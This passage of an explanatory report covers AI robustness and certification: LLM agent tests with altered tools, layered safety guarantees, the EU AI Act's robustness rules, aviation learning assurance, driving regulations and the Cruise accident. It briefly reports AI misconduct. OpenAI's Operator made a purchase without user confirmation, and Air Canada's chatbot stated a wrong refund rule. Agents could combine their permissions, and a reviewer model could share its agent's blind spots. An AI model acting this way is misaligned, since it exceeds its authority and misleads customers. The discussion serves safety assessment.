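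These losses are much larger than the earlier study's near-perfect scores for changed formats would suggest. A date in an unfamiliar format is still the right date, whereas an agent given a wrong procedure can recover only by checking another source, which agents seldom did. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, spread over 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the normal version, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A falsely described tool still works, so the agent gets no error message.

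Xu and colleagues describe an agent that follows an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules forbid. The same could happen at the shop, which can guard against it by moving rules from the document into the program that checks refunds. If customers have 30 days to return an item, the program can compare the dates itself and block late refunds even when the document is out of date. An outdated document could still lead the agent to reject a valid claim.

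### Guarantees in layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose three checks for an agent, each with its own probability of success. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

1. The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes a camera into a bathroom.
2. The *operational layer* uses sensor data to check whether the surroundings are within the ODD. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
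3. The *functional layer* controls the movement itself and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=p_U\;p_{O|U}\;p_{F|OU}$$

where $p_U$ is the user layer's success rate, and the other two factors are the success rates of the later layers in cases where the earlier ones succeeded. If engineers know only how often each layer succeeds overall, they can still add up the failure rates, which gives a lower limit:

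$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge p_U+p_O+p_F-2$$

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, which give a limit of 77%. To guarantee 99.9% in this way, each layer would have to fail in no more than about one run in 3,000.

Both formulas are correct, but the worked example contains mistakes. Another formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, 2% for each pair, and gives 83.0%. Bensalem and colleagues present this as a lower limit, but the exact value from the same figures is 82.6%. The difference is the 0.4% of runs in which all three layers fail, which the formula wrongly counts as safe. The product formula, which is also exact, gives 85.7%, so its inputs are inconsistent with the stated failure rates. To match those rates, $p_{O|U}$ would have to be 0.87/0.95, or about 91.6%, instead of the 94% used in the example.

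Real probabilities are also hard to measure, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Testers can count a whole conversation as one example, but different conversations may still depend on the same outdated policy. Customers' requests change over time, and a new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues call the formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

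Layers that run on the same model may fail together. The formulas above allow for this dependence, but it matters when engineers expect one layer to catch another's mistakes. Suppose that the refund agent proposes a wrong refund in 2% of cases, and that a reviewing model misses 5% of wrong refunds written by testers. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate that 0.1% of cases end in a wrong refund. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and misses half of the agent's own mistakes, the true figure is 1%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

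Bensalem and colleagues also argue that an adequate design needs at least three layers. Their proof requires one layer to finish checking authorisation and policy before the agent observes anything. If a design with fewer layers performs the checks one after another, they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the result close to true by definition. The refund agent doesn't fit the requirement well, because whether an $80 refund complies with the policy depends on a date and a price that the agent has to look up. An engineer could move that check to the operational layer, but then the user layer could not guarantee compliance in advance. It is still good practice to check the request, the circumstances and the action separately, each as soon as the necessary information is available.

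### Permitted actions and good answers

An agent that rejects every claim stays within the $500 limit and gives the same outcome in every run. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer in their design could similarly block every action and still meet its contract. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the share of valid claims that the agent rejects. It can check that limit only with test cases, including unusual but valid claims.

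An agent with no tools can also do harm through the text it produces, without exceeding any permission. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to attend a funeral, and the airline later refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims made after travel. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

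Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a right answer is a failure if the reasoning behind it is unsound. An agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person succeeds. This is useful because an agent that approves a valid refund for a bad reason may approve an invalid one next time. However, testers can read only the reasoning the model writes out, which may not be how it reached its answer.

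Action limits are weaker for agents with general tools. A tool that refunds only the original card has a clear limit, but an agent with a web browser can fill in any payment form it finds. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Several agents can also combine their permissions to do something that none of them could do alone. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it.

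In their draft, Hsu and colleagues consider a single ordinary profile too broad to be useful for platforms on which staff build their own agents. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees build agents on one such platform. Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform guarantee an upper limit instead: no agent can exceed a stated level of autonomy, use a prohibited class of action or reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample would refute this claim. They note that the guarantee "attests to containment only", which is about as much as anyone can guarantee for open-ended use. For example, a bank that removes the payment tool can be sure that no prompt will trigger a payment through it, but it cannot list the prompts that will get sound advice.

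In a narrow deployment, developers can similarly control some of the system's text. If the shop's agent answers policy questions only by sending a passage from the approved policy page, it cannot invent a refund rule. It may still choose the wrong passage, but testers can count how often that happens.

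## What regulators require and what approval establishes

An online shop can decide for itself when its refund agent is good enough. The maker of an aircraft or a driverless car usually has to satisfy an authority as well, and the EU's AI Act will impose similar duties on providers of other high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The three sets of rules differ in what they mean by robustness and in what approval establishes:

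| | EU AI Act | European civil aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of robustness | An "appropriate level" of resilience to errors and faults | Stable output for ordinary inputs and acceptable performance in adverse ones, within the ODD | No single definition, but no unreasonable risk within the ODD |
| Main evidence | The provider's tests and technical documents | A controlled development process and measured performance | An authority's audits and tests, or a safety case |
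| What approval says | The system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose | The aircraft design meets the safety rules | The vehicle type meets the regulation, or the operator may drive in named places |

The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own laws, so its article on robustness doesn't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. Lawmakers must still take the Act's requirements into account when they write those laws.

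### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this with backup systems or fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs become future inputs.

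A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. A provider who has tested a system only in bad weather has therefore addressed only part of the article. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both call for resilience against disruptions to performance.

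The article sets no error rate, list of conditions or tolerance, and doesn't specify whether the loss must be low on average or stay within a limit in every condition. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, but a single average would satisfy the wording of that requirement. The provider of a system like detector A could therefore declare an accuracy of 98.23%. Article 13, on transparency, also requires the instructions to give the level of robustness that the provider tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider that knew about a 40% error rate in fog would have to list fog among those circumstances.

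None of this binds providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, cites late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

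For most of the listed uses, the provider will carry out the conformity assessment itself. "Approval" then means that the provider has declared, with supporting documents, that the system meets the requirements. An authority can check the documents later, but it doesn't have to test the system before sale.

### The missing robustness standard

Because the Act is general, providers need technical standards to know what to do. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the matching legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden then shifts to the authorities to show otherwise.

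The Commission requested ten kinds of standard in May 2023, including one for robustness. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets some drafts skip the final vote. By October 2026 only one of the requested standards had been published, and it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work.

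The robustness standard seems to be much further behind. In December 2025, the plan was for a single document, prEN 18229-2, to cover both accuracy and robustness. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave that number to a draft on transparency and listed no robustness part. Accuracy now has its own draft, Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A project page from the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a new Part 5 on robustness. If the robustness work did move to Part 5, that left 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission must still review the finished standard before listing it.

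CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case the standards were not ready by 2027. Guidance can help a provider choose tests, but only a listed standard brings the presumption of conformity.

### The Spanish guideline

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a practical guideline on robustness (AESIA, 2025). The guideline, revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding and relies on the draft standard as it then stood. AESIA advises providers that a system should detect when it is operating outside its intended domain and be able to stop in a controlled way if its robustness there cannot be guaranteed.

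AESIA describes robustness through five properties. Four (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) match those in ISO's standard on formal methods, and AESIA applies them to rule systems and decision trees as well as neural networks. The fifth is reliability, or consistency between earlier and later results. Some of AESIA's examples set clear limits. An AI-controlled insulin pump, for instance, must keep every dose within the manufacturer's recommended range even when its inputs change slightly.

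A longer example concerns a system that sorts complaints into true and false reports. The worst error is to label a true complaint false, because nobody may then deal with it properly. AESIA's test works as follows:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false complaints from the verification data.
2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
3. Use the list to change 5% of the words in each complaint at random.
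4. Measure how much the system's output varies between the original and the changed versions.

Randomly replacing 10 words in a 200-word complaint is an easy test to run, and it can reveal a system that relies on a few keywords. But a random substitution can change the complaint's meaning, for example by removing the word "not", so a different answer may be correct. Random words also don't resemble the spelling mistakes and regional expressions in real complaints.

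The test set contains equal numbers of true and false complaints, so the average error rate on it may also differ from the rate in use. The provider should therefore report the error rate for true complaints separately.

AESIA acknowledges that such results apply only near the samples tested and recommends extending the tests. A provider that follows the guideline will have a documented procedure and some useful measurements, but will still have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

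### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards will leave this kind of decision open. They distinguish the "robustness of what", meaning what must remain stable, from the "robustness to what", meaning the changes that the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model, so a standard that covers every AI system can specify little about either.

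They illustrate this with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. Both report the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. The studies test for very different things:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue samples | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
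| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US collection |
| Change tested | Six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | A different population of patients |
| Measures | AUROC before and after attack; share of successful attacks | AUROC in China and in the United States |

A good result in one column is almost no evidence of a good result in the other. A network may resist all six attacks but fail on X-rays from another country, or work in both countries but be easy to fool. A standard that required only "a robustness test" would accept either network.

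However, the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Tamponi and colleagues draw. Tissue samples also differ between laboratories, and someone could tamper with an X-ray. The research teams' choice of different tests doesn't show that the two systems need different ones. A regulator could reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems, and a general standard could include that requirement. But a general standard couldn't set the acceptable drop in AUROC for a tuberculosis clinic or list the scanners that the test should cover.

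*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes the case for general standards. It recommends a small set of requirements for all sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. On robustness, it argues that a standard can specify how providers must choose their measures and under what conditions they must test, although it cannot list every technique or prescribe how to measure every system. The brief gives its authors' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's position.

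This would open providers' choices to inspection. If the standard required providers to justify leaving out other hospitals, an auditor could reject a tuberculosis test that used images from only one hospital. JRC also warns against requirements that are too abstract, and notes that documents containing only advice cannot give a presumption of conformity.

Tamponi and colleagues reply that JRC wants standards to be both generic and specific enough to apply, which they consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission goes further than the brief in its formal request, asking for at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. They propose keeping the general standards and adding a layer for each domain that would list the likely changes in input, their causes and ways to reduce the damage. A public repository would hold current tests and benchmarks, and providers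 could add new methods without waiting years for a revision.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because JRC also allows for sector-specific additions, but they differ over how many are needed. The delays support JRC's position in one respect, because if CEN and CENELEC cannot finish ten general standards in three years, a separate set for each domain would take even longer. But under a general standard without the additions, each provider would set its own thresholds, and two providers of the same kind of system could both declare conformity while using very different tolerances.

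### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities have long approved complex software, but their methods assume that people write it. In conventional airborne software, reviewers can trace each line of code to a requirement, and testers show that their tests run all of the code. Neither check is informative for a neural network. Nobody can trace one of its millions of parameters to a requirement, and a single image can run almost all of its code, which is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions.

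EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, a set of checks on how engineers collect data, train a model and install it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process that EASA developed with Daedalean, a company that makes flight-control software. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle, which makes a W:

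1. Engineers write requirements for the component that contains the model.
2. They collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing.
3. Before training, they fix the metrics, the candidate models and the method of choosing between them.
4. They train the models and use the validation data to choose one.
5. They evaluate the chosen model on the test data and pass its error rates and failure cases to the safety assessment.
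6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and use of memory.
8. They check independently that the data match the requirements and that everyone used them correctly.
9. They verify the complete component against the requirements from step 1.

The order of the steps prevents the test data from influencing which model is chosen, and Cima and colleagues require strict control over any exception. Steps 6 and 7 are included because converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware can change its behaviour.

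EASA's guidance distinguishes a trained model's stability from its robustness. Stability means that small variations in ordinary inputs should not change the output much, while robustness concerns adverse conditions, such as extreme or unusual inputs. Applicants have to verify both across the component's operational design domain (ODD), so a good average on the test data is not enough. This requirement is closer to setting a limit for each condition than to measuring expected loss, although the applicant still proposes the metrics and tolerances.

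### Failure rates and software levels

Aviation rules limit the probability of failure for an aircraft's systems but regulate software through its development process. The software guidelines, known as ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States, set more process objectives where a failure would do more harm:

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Process objectives |
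|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

The objectives include reviews, tests and independent checks. The guidelines state that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so the table row for Level A does not mean that Level A software fails at most once in a billion hours. When an authority accepts Level A software, it is agreeing that the developers took the greatest care the guidelines prescribe.

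Developers of a neural network can follow every step of a good process and still get a model that errs on 1 image in 50. However, they can measure that error rate, which designers of conventional software usually cannot do in any useful way. Learning assurance therefore requires both a controlled process and a performance measurement that engineers can use in the safety assessment.

How well this works depends on the severity of the failure. For the airport-sign alert described earlier, whose failure counts as minor, Pai derived a target that about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss could support. The same method cannot support the limit for catastrophic failures. Designers therefore have to ensure that the network's errors alone cannot have catastrophic effects, for example by adding a conventional backup or a monitor, so Cima and colleagues treat monitoring and filtering as part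 of the safety assessment.

These methods are not yet binding rules for AI in aviation, and Cima and colleagues' report creates no expectation of certification. EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is deliberately generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry it into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). Separately, EASA has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present.

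The joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to supply the detailed development process for learned components. If EASA accepts it as a means of compliance, it could serve the same purpose for these components as ED-12C does for conventional software. An approval based on it would then certify that the developers followed an accepted process and met the performance requirements in the ODD, but not that the ODD lists every condition that matters.

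### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves while a person in the driver's seat does something else. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An amendment raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. A national authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's safety documents and runs its own tests on a track and on the road.

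The regulation requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It sets no error rate for the camera and no maximum number of crashes per million miles. To make "preventable" testable, it includes a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and can then brake at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The automated car must avoid any crash that the model driver would avoid.

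This is almost purely a condition-by-condition requirement. It applies to a cut-in at any speed and distance within the regulated range, however rare the combination. The authority can test only a few of these combinations on a track, so it relies on the manufacturer's simulations and analysis for the rest. The car must also recognise the limits of its ODD and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the request.

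A lane-keeping system on a motorway needs far fewer scenarios than a robotaxi in a city, so UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which they planned to adopt in June 2026. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, together with tests and, after approval, reports from use on the road.

Two documents address what such a case should contain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards, one for faults, such as a broken sensor, and one for systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. Detector A's errors in fog are the second kind of problem. Engineers who use ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component, then requirements for its data, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

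UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher quoted earlier on software updates, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, lists the topics and hazards the case must address, and calls for independent assessment. It sets no permitted error rate or minimum mileage. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Conformity with UL 4600 means that an assessor judged the case complete and well supported under the standard's criteria, so a product with a weak safety target can conform if the assessor accepts the reasons for that target.

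### How an assurance case joins the evidence

An *assurance case*, or a safety case when it concerns safety, is a structured argument with evidence and stated assumptions that a system is acceptable for a given use. It starts with a main claim, for example that a car with detector B poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD. Engineers divide this into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence:

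| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector errs on at most 5% of images in each condition | Tests in each condition | Images in use resemble the test images | Staff label and compare a sample of new images |
| The car can stop within the distance it can see | A proof about the speed and braking controller | The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² | A monitor estimates the grip of the road |
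| The car responds safely when it leaves the ODD | Tests of the monitor and the fallback | Exits from the ODD resemble those in the tests | Engineers review every fallback |

The benefit comes from examining each assumption. The braking proof is worthless on ice unless something detects the ice, so the case needs a grip monitor, and someone must test how often that monitor misses ice. Each assumption needs its own evidence, until the engineers reach assumptions they are willing to accept openly.

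The argument also has to connect the claims. An error rate of 5% per image doesn't show that the car misses few pedestrians, because the errors may occur in successive images. A case that moved straight from the first row to the main claim would have a gap, and an assessor should find it even if every test result is correct.

UL 4600 adds *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. If the safety case assumes that the grip monitor misses ice at most once in 1,000 icy stretches, and records from the first winter show five misses in 1,000, that part of the argument has failed even if nobody has crashed. The manufacturer then has to change the car, the ODD or the argument.

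The method's weakness is that the people who write the argument usually want it to succeed. They can leave out an inconvenient hazard without saying anything false. Independent assessors reduce this risk, but they can also miss a hazard nobody has thought of.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

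Cruise had the state permits it needed, and the accident happened on an ordinary city street within its permitted area. American manufacturers don't need federal approval for driving software. To get a permit from California's vehicle department, a company has to define its ODD and certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The permit established that Cruise had made this declaration and that the department had accepted its application, but not that the car could recognise a person underneath it.

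The engineering firm Exponent later examined the accident for Cruise. It found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but not kept track of them. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. This is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a stationary car blocks traffic and other drivers may hit it. San Francisco's fire department had already complained about driverless cars that stopped in the way of its engines. But the fallback relied on nobody being under the car, and no monitor reliably checked for this.

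Road driving could easily have failed to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At the higher rate, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving that far without such a collision, and at the lower rate the chance is 95%. A staged test with a dummy under the car would have needed no mileage, but someone would have had to anticipate that scenario.

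After the accident, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would remain stationary after a collision like this one. A safety case for the new version would need evidence that the car recognises such collisions and that it doesn't stop dangerously in traffic after harmless contact.

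Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Regulators who rely on evidence from the road depend on the operator to report it accurately. Cruise changed the software within weeks but never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.
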